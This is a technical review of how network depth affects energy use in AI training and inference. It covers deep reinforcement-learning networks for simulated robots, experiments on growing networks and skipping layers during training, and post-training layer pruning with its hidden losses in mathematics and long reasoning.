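The strongest case for depth comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained simulated robots to reach target positions by trial and error, without demonstrations to copy. In their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, one network learns to recognise which future positions follow from an action, and a second learns to choose actions that lead towards the target. Networks for such tasks usually have 2 to 5 layers. Wang and colleagues compared 4-layer networks with networks of up to 64 layers on ten tasks, counting how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its target.

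| Task | Steps near target, 4 layers | Steps near target, 64 layers | Gain | Training hours, 4 and 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× | 5.1 and 24.0 |
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 | 2.5× | 10.0 and 19.5 |
| Ant robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× | 2.1 and 11.7 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× | 1.5 and 11.0 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× | 8.7 and 46.7 |
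| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× | 12.5 and 50.3 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 2 to 50 times, but a ratio means little when the shallow network scores almost zero. In the big maze, the humanoid improved about a thousandfold but still spent only 6% of its time near the target. On open ground, the 52-fold gain was a change from failure to success.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers for the ant robot in the big maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. Behaviour also changed with depth. On open ground, a humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall.

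Depth also improved performance more than width did. Networks with eight layers of width 256 outperformed networks with four layers of width 2,048 in all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them.

#### Training time and limits

The paper reports hours of training, not energy. Across the ten tasks, 16 times as many layers took between 1.6 and 7.4 times as long, presumably because simulating the robot takes time that doesn't depend on the network. For the humanoid in the U-shaped maze, Wang and colleagues went up to 1,024 layers:

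| Layers | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.2 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 73.8 | 120.9 | 134.2 |

These hours are lower than those in the first table for the same task by a constant factor of 2.7, which suggests shorter runs or faster chips. The 11% rise in time from 512 to 1,024 layers is a poor guide to the energy that another 512 layers would take. The network that chooses actions became unstable at 1,024 layers, so Wang and colleagues kept it at 512 and deepened only the networks that evaluate its actions. Even that should have added more than 11% to the time.

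A deeper network can sometimes reach a given result in less time than a shallow one. In seven of the ten tasks, the 64-layer networks passed the final score of SAC, a standard method with shallow networks, in less time than SAC took to train. On the easy pushing task, they took 1.9 hours and SAC took 8.3. On the task with a humanoid on open ground, they took 6.4 hours and SAC took 0.5. In two humanoid mazes, they did not pass SAC's final score.

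The gains from added depth depend heavily on the training method. SAC and similar methods performed no better with more than 4 layers. Contrastive learning also lost most of its advantage when trained on a fixed collection of recorded attempts. In two of three such tests, performance dropped sharply between 4 and 64 layers.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. One network gathered experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the experience came from a deep network, but both did badly when it came from a shallow network. Part of the benefit of depth is therefore that the robot explores more and collects better training data. A language model in pretraining learns from existing text and can't gain this way, so the robot results are weak evidence for adding layers to a language model before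 reinforcement learning begins.

### Testing several depths before the main run

A developer can find out how much depth helps on a particular task by training a few test networks first:

1. Choose a measure and test data that match the intended use, and look at each test set separately as well as at the average.
2. Train networks at the planned width, doubling the depth each time, on a fraction of the training text. Tune the learning rate again for each depth, or use a method such as CompleteP that lets it carry over.
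3. Repeat at least one of the runs from different random starting weights, to see how much results vary by chance.
4. Measure the electricity each run uses, and plot the result against it.
5. For each step in depth, divide the extra energy by the improvement. Stop at the last step that is worth its energy.

In the running example, test runs with 12, 24 and 48 layers on a tenth of the text would use about 225 kWh in total. Choosing 24 layers instead of 48 saves 635 kWh in the final run, so the tests save energy on average if they have more than about a 35% chance of changing the decision from 48 layers to 24. Narrower test networks would use less electricity, but they would make depth look worse than it is at width 2,048, because a 48-layer network of width 512 has a width-to-depth ratio of 11, well below the best ratio for its size.

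To choose a depth from the curve, the developer has to decide how much energy an improvement is worth. In the speaker experiment, someone willing to use 1 kWh for each 0.01-point reduction in error would stop at 50 layers, while a limit of 5 kWh would lead to 101 layers and a limit of 10 kWh to 200. This explains why Leguillier and colleagues place the bend in the curve between 101 and 200 layers but recommend 34 or 50 for general use. That limit should also account for the extra energy each added layer uses during experiments and in service.

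The language experiment by Muhtar and colleagues can serve as a rough first test for the running example, because it used the same network width and a tenth of the text. The energy for each unit of improvement more than doubled after 24 layers, which favours the 24-layer network. But the experiment stopped at 32 layers, so the developer would still need to test 48 layers.

#### When the test would miss a late jump

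The procedure assumes that a curve which has flattened will stay flat. That assumption would probably have led to the wrong choice for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze, where performance jumped at 64 layers. A developer who stopped after the runs with 4, 8 and 16 layers, which took 13.5 hours in total, would have concluded that depth didn't help.

The risk is greatest when every test network scores near zero or no better than guessing. A flat line at that level shows only that none of the networks can do the task yet. The MMLU scores in the language experiment, for example, give almost no information about what a deeper network could do. The risk is also higher when the measure counts only success or failure, and when the network gathers its own training data. It is lower when the measure improves smoothly from the start, as the speaker error did up to 419 layers.

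One extra run at about four times the depth where the curve flattened is a reasonable precaution in the risky cases. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer run would have added 17 hours and shown the jump. The vaulting behaviour appeared only at 256 layers, in a run that took 74 hours, so the extra run would not have shown it.

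## Using less energy while training a deep network

A developer who has chosen a network's depth can still reduce the electricity used to train it. Some methods run fewer layers for part of the training. Others produce a better network from the same amount of training, which saves energy only if the developer then trains a smaller network or uses less text. Nearly all published savings are reported in FLOPs rather than as measured time or electricity.

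Stopping any training run early saves FLOPs, so another way of saving them is worth using only if it harms the network less than stopping early would. In *InfiX-V1*, a report on a large language model, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves in which loss is proportional to compute^−0.0597. On those curves, cutting compute by 20% raises the loss by about 1.3%. The curves come from mixture-of-experts models of up to 3 billion parameters, so they are only a rough guide for other networks.

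In the language experiment by Muhtar and colleagues, going from 12 to 32 layers lowered the loss by only about 0.7%, so a training method that raises the loss by 0.7% could cancel the benefit of the 20 extra layers.

### Growing the network during training

Depth growth starts with a shallow network and adds layers partway through the run, usually copies of layers already trained. Suppose the 48-layer network in the running example spends its first 50 billion tokens as a 24-layer network. That half of the run takes half the compute, so the whole run takes 75%. For a single growth step:

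> share of compute saved = share of tokens before growth × (1 − starting depth ÷ final depth)

| Schedule for 100 billion tokens | FLOPs | Electricity (kWh) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 layers throughout | 1.45 × 10²¹ | 1,275 | – |
| 24 layers for half the tokens, then 48 | 1.09 × 10²¹ | 955 | 25% |
| 4 layers, then 4 more at each of 11 steps | 1.07 × 10²¹ | 945 | 26% |
| 1 layer for 80% of the tokens, then 48 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 275 | 78% |

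Growing the network from 24 to 48 layers in one step halfway through training adds 315 kWh to the energy used by the 24-layer run, compared with 635 kWh if all 48 layers are trained from the start. The finished network still has 48 layers, so this doesn't reduce the energy used for inference.

#### MIDAS and LIDAS

MIDAS, a method from 2024, and LIDAS, a variant that *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* introduced, both use the schedule with 11 steps. At each step, they insert four layers near the middle of the network and copy the optimiser state along with the parameters. Each stage's length is proportional to its depth, so the shallow stages are short. The network reaches full depth before the learning rate starts to fall, which happens 85% of the way through the run.

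The two methods copy different layers. When a network grows from 8 layers to 12, the new orders are:

> MIDAS: 1 2 3 4, **1 2 3 4**, 5 6 7 8
>
> LIDAS: 1 2 3 4 5 6, **3 4 5 6**, 7 8

The copies start out identical to the originals and drift apart as training continues.

The larger test trained a network with 24 layers of width 2,048, like the shallower network in the running example, on 400 billion tokens. Growing the network took 78% of the FLOPs of ordinary training. The 29% speedup the paper reports is the inverse of the same ratio (1 ÷ 0.776). Ordinary training used 128 A100 chips for 4.5 days, so growing the network would have saved about 3,100 chip-hours if utilisation stayed the same.

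LIDAS matched the ordinary network's loss of 1.96 on unseen text, and MIDAS came close at 1.97. According to the fitted curve, simply cutting the compute by 22% would have raised the loss by about 1.5%. LIDAS also raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, although its lead shrank to 1.3 points when all the networks ended their training with mathematical text.

#### Starting from almost nothing

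In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) trained networks with no layers or one layer for 80% of the steps, then expanded them to full depth. For a 60-layer network with 7 billion parameters, this took about a fifth of the compute of full-depth training, and the final loss was within 0.2%. In a control experiment, a full-depth network trained from scratch for only the last fifth of the steps ended with a clearly higher loss, so the shallow phase had helped.

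The saving is smaller for small networks. A 12-layer model in the same study has 124 million parameters, but 39 million of them are in the token tables, which the version without layers also uses, so Bu's formula gives a saving of 55% instead of 80%. In the running example, the output table requires about twice as much arithmetic as one layer, and including it lowers the saving from 78% to about 75%.

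Bu also derives an estimate of the extra loss, assuming a simpler (convex) training problem than real networks pose. If the new layers start from random weights, it is:

> extra loss ≈ share of total learning rate applied before growth × (best loss of small network − best loss of large network)

This supports keeping the learning rate high after growth. But it also predicts that growing the network 80% of the way through training carries a penalty of roughly 80% of the gap between a one-layer and a 60-layer network, far more than Bu measured. The support for growing so late therefore comes from the experiments.

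#### Growth in a large model

InfiX-V1 has 209 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active, and trained on 13.4 trillion tokens. Its developers grew it four times, once by adding layers and three times by adding experts or using more of them per token. In tests on smaller models, they grew 12 layers to 18 and 16 to 24, and fitted two curves:

> ordinary training: loss = 2.426 × C^−0.0597
>
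> depth growth: loss = 2.394 × C^−0.0597

To reach the same loss, growing the network takes (2.394 ÷ 2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.80 of the compute, a saving of 20%. The fit gives both curves the same exponent, so it implies the same saving at every scale, which may not hold for larger models. The saving is much lower than Bu's figure partly because a network that grows by half can save at most a third of the compute.

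*InfiX-V1* compares the full-size model with other companies' models and reports about eight times the "intelligence per compute" of the next best. That figure can't be attributed to growth, since the models also differ in training data and design.

#### What growth changes later

Growing a network during training saves electricity only if the developer doesn't use the saved compute to train longer. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) keeps total FLOPs equal, so its growing networks process more tokens than a full-depth network would. This comparison can show a gain in quality, but both approaches should use about the same amount of electricity.

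A grown network may also have fewer layers that can be pruned. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 24-layer network in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* was close to its final accuracy by layer 18. The grown networks kept improving up to the last layer, and skipping late layers reduced their performance more. The pattern may differ for images. In *Growing to See* (2026), skipping many of the later layers disturbed the rest of a grown network less than in an ordinary one.

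### Skipping layers at random

Layer dropout, or stochastic depth, is a 2016 method that skips some of a network's layers at random during training without removing any of them. According to *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025), it sped up the training of a 110-layer image network by 40% with no increase in error. LayerDrop applied the idea to transformers in 2020. Layer dropout then fell out of use in large language models. Dropout was meant to prevent overfitting, and these models have little chance to overfit because they are usually trained on each text only once.

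Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, looked for a version that suits current language models, using more than 2,400 training runs. For each text sequence, a layer with skipping probability p does one of two things:

> with probability 1 − p: next x = x + F(x) ÷ (1 − p)
>
> with probability p: next x = x

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the layer's average contribution the same. It also means that a learning rate tuned without skipping still works at most skipping rates.

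In the best recipe, p rises steadily from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last, and p in every layer falls steadily to zero by the end of training. Each of these two changes halves the average p, so the saving is a quarter of the maximum. A maximum of 80% saves 20% of the compute in the layers, or about 255 kWh for the 48-layer network. Early in training the network uses 60% of its layers on average, and by the end it uses all of them, so the method resembles growing the network gradually.

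The direction of the skipping schedule strongly affects the loss. In a model with 906 million parameters and at a 20% saving, skipping that faded out raised the loss by 1.55%, while skipping that increased over time raised it by 7.04%.

| Parameters | FLOPs saved | Change in loss | Expected from cutting compute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 10% | +0.8% | +0.6% |
| 906 million | 5% | −0.1% | +0.3% |
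| 906 million | 10% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| 906 million | 20% | +1.6% | +1.3% |
| 1.8 billion | 15% | −0.7% | +1.0% |
| 3.9 billion | 20% | +0.8% | +1.3% |
| 8.2 billion | 25% | No ordinary run to compare | +1.7% |

The last column applies the fitted curve from *InfiX-V1*. By that test, skipping is worthwhile at moderate rates and in larger models, but skipping enough to save 20% in the 906-million-parameter model is no better than training for less time. The paper's headline saving of "up to 25%" comes from the 8.2-billion-parameter run, which has no matching run without skipping, so its effect on quality is unknown.

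These savings are also measured in FLOPs. The recipe skips layers separately for each sequence, so a chip still has to load a layer's weights if any sequence in the batch uses that layer. Training time falls in proportion to FLOPs only when arithmetic, rather than data movement, limits the speed. In a pipeline, the last stages would have less work than the first and spend more time idle unless engineers divided the layers differently.

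Layer dropout also makes a network more tolerant of losing layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues skipped every other layer of a 3.9-billion-parameter network trained without dropout, its loss rose from 1.73 to 6.45, compared with a rise from 1.75 to 2.13 in the network trained with dropout. That is still a 22% increase, so a developer removing half the layers would probably need to retrain the network anyway. Dropping only alternate layers during training prepares the network best for losing scattered layers, but it doesn't help with cutting layers off the end.

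### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer saves parameters by reusing its layers. If the running example stored 12 layers of width 2,048 and applied each four times, it would have a depth of 48, but its layers would have 0.60 billion parameters instead of 2.42 billion. Training it on 100 billion tokens would still take 1.45 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the same as with 48 separate layers.

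The saving from looping is in memory. A common training set-up keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. Looping would cut this total from 39 gigabytes to 10. The activations for one sequence of 2,048 tokens would still take 23 gigabytes, because the backward pass uses the values from all 48 layer applications.

Using less memory can save some energy indirectly. The developer may not have to recompute activations, and chips that share a training run have fewer gradients to exchange.

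Looping reduces training FLOPs only if the network makes fewer passes through the block for some of the text. Making two passes for the first half of the tokens and four for the second would save 25% compared with four passes throughout, the same as doubling the depth at the halfway point. Networks grown by copying also resemble looped networks in some ways. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that the middle blocks of grown networks take on similar, repeating roles, even though their weights are free to differ.

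### Making each layer do more

Many late layers contribute little in ordinary training, so a developer can also try to make them contribute more. Muhtar and colleagues combined four changes: longer training texts, stronger weight decay, attention heads that share some of their weights (grouped-query attention), and mixture-of-experts layers. They trained every network on 10 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests.

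| Network | Accuracy (%) | Share of effective layers | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, width 2,048 | 39.5 | 0.75 | – |
| 32 layers, width 1,536 | 39.0 | 0.53 | About the same |
| With 4,096-token texts instead of 1,024 | 40.0 | 0.59 | About 16% more |
| With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.3 | 41.4 | 0.63 | No further change |
| With shared attention weights and experts | 44.1 | 0.75 | Similar number of active parameters |

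The reported gain of 4.6 points, the difference between the first and last rows, is a gain in quality. The paper reports no saving in training, and the longer texts increase compute by about 16%, according to the n/(12N) formula for comparing tokens.

More than half of the gain comes in the last step, which also changes the size of the network. Muhtar and colleagues describe all these networks as having 1.2 billion parameters, but for the mixture-of-experts version this counts only the active parameters. Its published dimensions imply roughly 8 billion in total, and the extra parameters take up memory.

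The mixture of experts probably accounts for most of that step. In a separate test at equal compute, sharing one set of attention keys and values among all 16 heads lowered perplexity only from 14.52 to 14.47. Replacing a dense network of about a billion parameters with a mixture of experts with the same number of active parameters lowered it from 14.52 to 13.82. (The paper's text puts the improvement at over 2, but its table gives 0.7.) The corresponding reduction in loss is more than twice the reduction from going from 12 to 32 layers in the earlier experiment. On the fitted curve, it is worth about 27% of the training compute.

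These gains lower energy use only if the developer aims for the same quality as the ordinary network, not higher. In the running example, that could mean training a 24-layer network with experts instead of a dense 48-layer one, if the chips have enough memory.

### Pruning before training ends

Pruning early in training makes the remaining steps use less energy. If a developer removed half of the 48 layers after 10 billion tokens, the whole run would use about 700 kWh instead of 1,275, a saving of 45%. Ordinary chips can achieve this saving because the pruned model is a shallower network.

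The fairer comparison is with a network that had 24 layers from the start. Training that network takes 640 kWh, and the 60 kWh saved is enough to train it on about 10 billion more tokens. So early pruning is worthwhile only if a short period at 48 layers helps the network more than 10% extra text would. The layer-dropout results give some reason to doubt this, since reducing the active depth over time did much worse than increasing it. But they aren't a direct test, because Elhoushi and colleagues put all the layers back at the end.

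Sparse pruning needs hardware support. If half the weights are zero in no particular pattern, an ordinary chip still multiplies by the zeros, and software that skips them usually adds enough overhead to cancel the gain. NVIDIA chips since the A100 can speed up multiplication when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The backward pass uses the same weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros have to fit this pattern along both rows and columns.

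Even then, the saving is smaller than the share of weights removed. Training uses 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Four of these are for multiplying by the weights, and the chip can halve them. The other two compute the weights' gradients from activations and incoming gradients, neither of which is sparse. Setting half the weights to zero therefore saves at most a third of the arithmetic.

### Combining the methods

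Growth works alongside mixture-of-experts layers, both in InfiX-V1 and in Bu's smaller tests. It combines less well with scaling down the signal entering later layers, one remedy for the curse of depth. Adding this scaling to LIDAS in the 24-layer network lowered accuracy on math word problems from 18.6% to 17.3%.

The savings from growth and layer dropout would overlap, because both methods save compute mainly by leaving out layers early in training, and dropout can't skip a layer that hasn't been added yet. Elhoushi and colleagues haven't tested their recipe on mixture-of-experts models, which limits its use for many current designs. The evidence for Muhtar and colleagues' full recipe comes only from networks with about 1.2 billion active parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, far less text than developers now use.

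For the running example, one growth step at the halfway point is the easiest method to try. The tests for choosing a depth already include a 48-layer run on 10 billion tokens. A second run that grows from 24 to 48 layers would use about 96 kWh, and growth would save about 320 kWh in the final run. This trial saves energy on average if growth has more than a 30% chance of matching ordinary training.

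## Removing layers after training

Removing layers from a trained network takes little energy in itself, but it is hard to find out what the shortened network can no longer do, because the usual tests miss much of the damage.

### The procedure

1. Choose how many layers to remove, and collect sample text that resembles the intended use.
2. Run the text through the model and score each layer by how much it matters.
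3. Remove the lowest-scoring layers and join up the layers on either side.
4. Retrain the shortened network briefly.
5. Test it on the tasks it will have to do, including any that require long written answers.

Most scores measure either similarity or loss. A similarity score compares the list of numbers entering a layer with the list leaving it. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the layer counts as dispensable. The same comparison works for a block of neighbouring layers:

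> distance = arccos(cosine similarity of the block's input and output) ÷ π

The distance is 0 when the directions are the same and 0.5 when they are at right angles. All the distances can be computed from one pass through the sample text. A layer's loss score is how much the loss rises when that layer is skipped, so each layer needs a separate pass.

Scores for single layers don't reliably predict the effect of removing several. Removing one layer changes what every later layer receives, so removing two layers together can do a lot of harm even if removing either one alone does none. A more careful search removes one layer, scores the rest again and repeats.

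Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, scored layers on 64 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Testing the running example on that much text, skipping each of its 48 layers in turn, would take one H100 about 80 seconds and use about 0.03 kWh. Rescoring after each of 24 removals would use at most 0.5 kWh. Retraining uses far more energy. The remaining 24 layers need 6.4 kWh per billion tokens, so a short retraining on 328 million tokens uses about 2 kWh, and one on 50 billion tokens, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, uses 320 kWh.

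### How many layers can go

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) made depth pruning prominent with *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, which used a common test to show how many layers could be removed. They took seven downloadable models, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers, and removed from each the block of layers whose input and output differed least. They then retrained the models on 164 or 328 million tokens. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, so each experiment could run on a single GPU.

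Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | About 35% |
| Phi-2 | About 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | About 20% |

The easiest blocks to remove were usually late in the network, just before the last layer, which has to stay. Consistent with the curse of depth, these layers change the signal only slightly, so removing them barely changes the input to the layers that follow. Cutting the layers just before the last one, without scoring them, worked about as well as choosing blocks by score if the network was retrained afterward, but very badly if it wasn't.

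The finding that half the layers can be removed holds for Llama 2 on question-answering tests, but the same paper contains two results that limit it. After retraining, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with the share of layers removed. When Gromov and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers.

### Choosing the layers

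Which layers can be removed also depends on how the developer looks for them. Kim and colleagues used seven search methods to remove seven or nine layers from three models with 8 billion parameters. They scored the results either by perplexity on web text or by how strongly the model favoured the right answers to commonsense questions. Scoring by perplexity mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while scoring by questions removed layers scattered through it.

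When the simplest search removed nine layers from Qwen3 8B, average perplexity was 32 if web text guided the choice of layers and about 54,000 if the questions did. Yet the two versions scored 54.7% and 53.3%, respectively, on six multiple-choice tests. A model with a perplexity of 54,000 can barely predict the next token, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have missed that it could no longer write coherent text.

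Calibration, meaning the choice of sample data and score, affected perplexity and which layers were removed more than the search method did. Accuracy changed by up to 5.8 points with the calibration and up to 7.5 with the search method, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that calibration matters more than search doesn't hold for accuracy. Kim and colleagues ran each setting once. They also changed the sample text and the score together, so the experiment can't show how much the text alone matters.

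Longer searches for which layers to remove improved accuracy only slightly. On Llama 3 8B with seven layers removed, the simplest search took nine minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy, compared with 74.6% before pruning. The best search took 71 minutes and reached 60.9%, and the slowest took nearly four hours and reached 60.1%. Even the slowest used only about 1.2 kWh at the chip's rated 300 watts, so the reason to prefer a simple search is the time it saves.

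#### When similarity fails

A similarity score measures changes in direction but not in size, so a layer that doubled every number in the list would look useless. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines similarity with a measure of how much each layer changes the signal. One of its two versions gives extra weight to unusually large changes. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests for Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining.

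| Layers removed (of 32) | Similarity alone (%) | SimDiff, better version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| 6 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| 8 | 36.8 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| 12 | 38.7 | 41.2 |

Similarity alone worked as well as SimDiff when up to six layers were removed, but its performance collapsed at eight. On Llama 2 7B, similarity alone stayed fairly stable, so a score that works for one model can fail on another. SimDiff is safer but can also fail. With 12 layers removed from Mistral 7B, perplexity was 1,833 using similarity alone, 48 with one version of SimDiff and 1,131 with the other, although the paper describes both versions as stable.

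Guessing would score about 34% on these eight tests. Chen and colleagues report that the model with 12 layers removed retains 66% of its original performance, but a model that guessed every answer would retain 54%. The pruned model kept about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing. A little over two hours of retraining brought it back to about 50%.

### What the network loses first

Removing layers harms mathematics, programming and long reasoning before it harms general knowledge. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers generated by the original models. In their best case, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests but 63% on tasks that required written answers. Among the written tasks, performance fell much less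 on summarising news articles than on mathematics or code.

They then made it easier for the pruned models to recover by retraining them on the same kind of school mathematics problem used in the test. They also tested the models on sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6.

| Accuracy (%) | Unpruned | Pruned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, word problems | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
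| Qwen2.5 7B, word problems | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, single-digit answers | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Average of three models, single-digit answers | 72.5 | 29 | 51.1 |

In the single-digit tests, the pruned models got the sum wrong on the first token, so the buildup of small errors over a long answer cannot be the only reason pruned models fail.

Most failures on the word problems come from faulty logic, though, rather than arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues had a language model classify 100 wrong answers from Qwen2.5 7B before pruning and 100 after pruning and retraining. Faulty logic accounted for 67 of the errors before and 66 after, and pure calculation errors for 14 before and 23 after. Since the model's overall error rate rose from about 11% to about 71%, these counts imply that logic errors rose from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and calculation errors from under 2% to 16%.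 Shrestha and colleagues describe the number of logic errors as nearly unchanged, but they are comparing samples fixed at 100 wrong answers each.

With ten times the retraining data, the pruned Qwen model improved on word problems but got worse on one of the programming tests, and its average across written tasks hardly changed. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that NVIDIA had cut from 32 layers to 16 and retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it reached about half the unpruned model's score on word problems. NVIDIA reported stronger results after additional post-training, so this is weak evidence of a permanent loss, but it shows that tens of billions of tokens may not be enough to restore performance.

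Removing layers damages long reasoning even more. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 8B on AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems can take the model thousands of tokens to solve. The introduction describes a collapse after the removal of a single layer, but in the main experiment AIME accuracy mostly held after one layer was removed and collapsed after two or three. MMLU accuracy declined only gradually. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the original performance. The collapse is clear, although small differences in accuracy mean little on a set of only 30 problems.

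Multiple-choice tests hide these losses partly because picking an answer is easier than producing one. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looked at questions that a model could answer both ways before pruning. It reports that pruned models often still chose the right option but could no longer write the answer unaided. A developer pruning a model for a chatbot should therefore test it by having it write answers.

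### Was training the removed layers a waste?

These experiments show that developers wasted energy on training the removable layers only if the network works as well without those layers and training could have produced the same network without them. If both were true in the running example, 24 of the 48 layers would represent about 635 kWh of wasted electricity.

The first premise holds for some models on some tests, but the evidence against it is strong. Loss on ordinary text rises with every block removed, and performance on mathematics drops almost immediately. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed each layer of another 7-billion-parameter model in turn, almost every removal hurt its performance on competition problems. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that mathematics questions depend on a wider range of layers in Llama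 3.1 8B than commonsense questions do. If different tasks depend on different layers, a general-purpose model may have few layers that can be removed without hurting performance on any task.

The need for retraining also suggests that the removed layers contributed something, since removing an idle layer would do no damage. Gromov and colleagues argue that retraining mainly repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap, and the small amount of text they needed supports this. But the incomplete recovery on mathematics suggests that some of the removed layers had abilities that the remaining layers lacked.

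The second premise is harder to test because a finished network might not need a layer that helped it learn. During training, the extra layers shape the gradients that reach the others, and pruning experiments don't show what the others would have learned without them. Testing the premise requires training a shallower network from the start and comparing it with the deeper one at equal quality.

The results on growing networks do support a weaker version of the claim, that some of the computation in the extra layers was avoidable, although those networks kept all their layers at the end. Extra layers brought small gains in Muhtar and colleagues' experiment, which also suggests that late layers can add little for the energy they use. That is a good reason to test a shallower design next time, but it doesn't show that the layers were useless.

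### What a shallower network saves per use

Removing half the layers halves the arithmetic in the layers, and also halves the data that the chip has to read. To write a token for a single user, the chip reads every weight from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. It also reads values stored in each layer for the earlier tokens. In the running example, with 16-bit numbers and the 50,257-token vocabulary:

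| For each token written | 48 layers | 24 layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the layers (billion FLOPs) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Arithmetic in the output table (billion FLOPs) | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| All weights read (GB) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 48% |
| Values stored for 2,048 earlier tokens (GB) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |

The saving in electricity will be smaller, and has to be estimated because pruning studies tend to measure speed instead. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B generated 1.29 times as many tokens per second with eight of its 32 layers removed, and 1.49 times as many with 12 removed. If the chip's power draw stayed the same, energy per token would fall by 22% and 33%. Shrestha and colleagues measured a similar speed-up of about 1.3 times with a quarter of the layers removed. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) covers a larger model, Qwen3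 14B, but reports delay and memory, not electricity.

Speed-ups should be reported with the accuracy of the same pruned model. The highlights of *SimDiff* list a 1.49-fold speed-up alongside over 91% retained performance. The 91% comes from Llama 2 7B with a quarter of its layers removed, while the speed-up comes from Llama 3.1 8B with 12 layers removed, which had an accuracy of around 40%.

Energy measurements on models of different sizes give another rough estimate of the savings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters used 2.7 to 3.0 times as much chip energy per token as one with 8 billion. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family raised energy per token 7.3-fold. The paper calls this increase super-linear, but it is much smaller than the 70-fold increase in parameters. If energy rises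 smoothly between those sizes, halving the parameters would save about 40% of the energy per token based on the first set of measurements and 28% based on the second. Larger models are wider as well as deeper, so neither figure isolates the effect of depth.

The closest direct measurement comes from a different kind of compression. *Accuracy and Consumption analysis from a compressed model by CompactifAI* (2025), a test of a commercial compression product, found that total energy use fell by 30% to 39%. The graphics chip used 44% to 50% less energy, but the server's ordinary processor used only 6% to 18% less. Making a network shallower would probably also leave much of the ordinary processor's energy use unchanged.

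Savings in electricity can be smaller than savings in FLOPs. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) measured models that discard parts of an image before processing it and found energy savings of 3% to 28%, whereas earlier work had reported savings of 40% to 60% in FLOPs or delay.

#### Idle chips and shared batches

Idle power also limits the saving. *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives an idle draw of about 69 watts for an H100. Suppose such a chip draws 400 watts when busy, answers requests for six hours a day and sits idle the rest of the time. It uses 3.6 kWh a day. A network that finishes the same work in half the time would cut this to 2.6 kWh, a saving of 27% instead of 50%. The saving is larger if the operator fills the free time with other work or uses fewer chips.

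The number of requests a chip handles at once affects energy per token much more than depth does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that going from one request at a time to 64 cut energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47, because each reading of the weights then serves 64 tokens. Halving the depth can at most halve it. Depth pruning may help indirectly by freeing memory for more simultaneous requests, but only if there are enough users to send them.

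#### Longer answers

A pruned model can use less energy per token but more per answer if its answers are longer. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* that each request uses a fixed amount of energy plus some for every token written, so a longer answer can use less energy per token on average but more in total. If pruning cuts energy per token by 40%, an answer 1.7 times as long cancels the saving.

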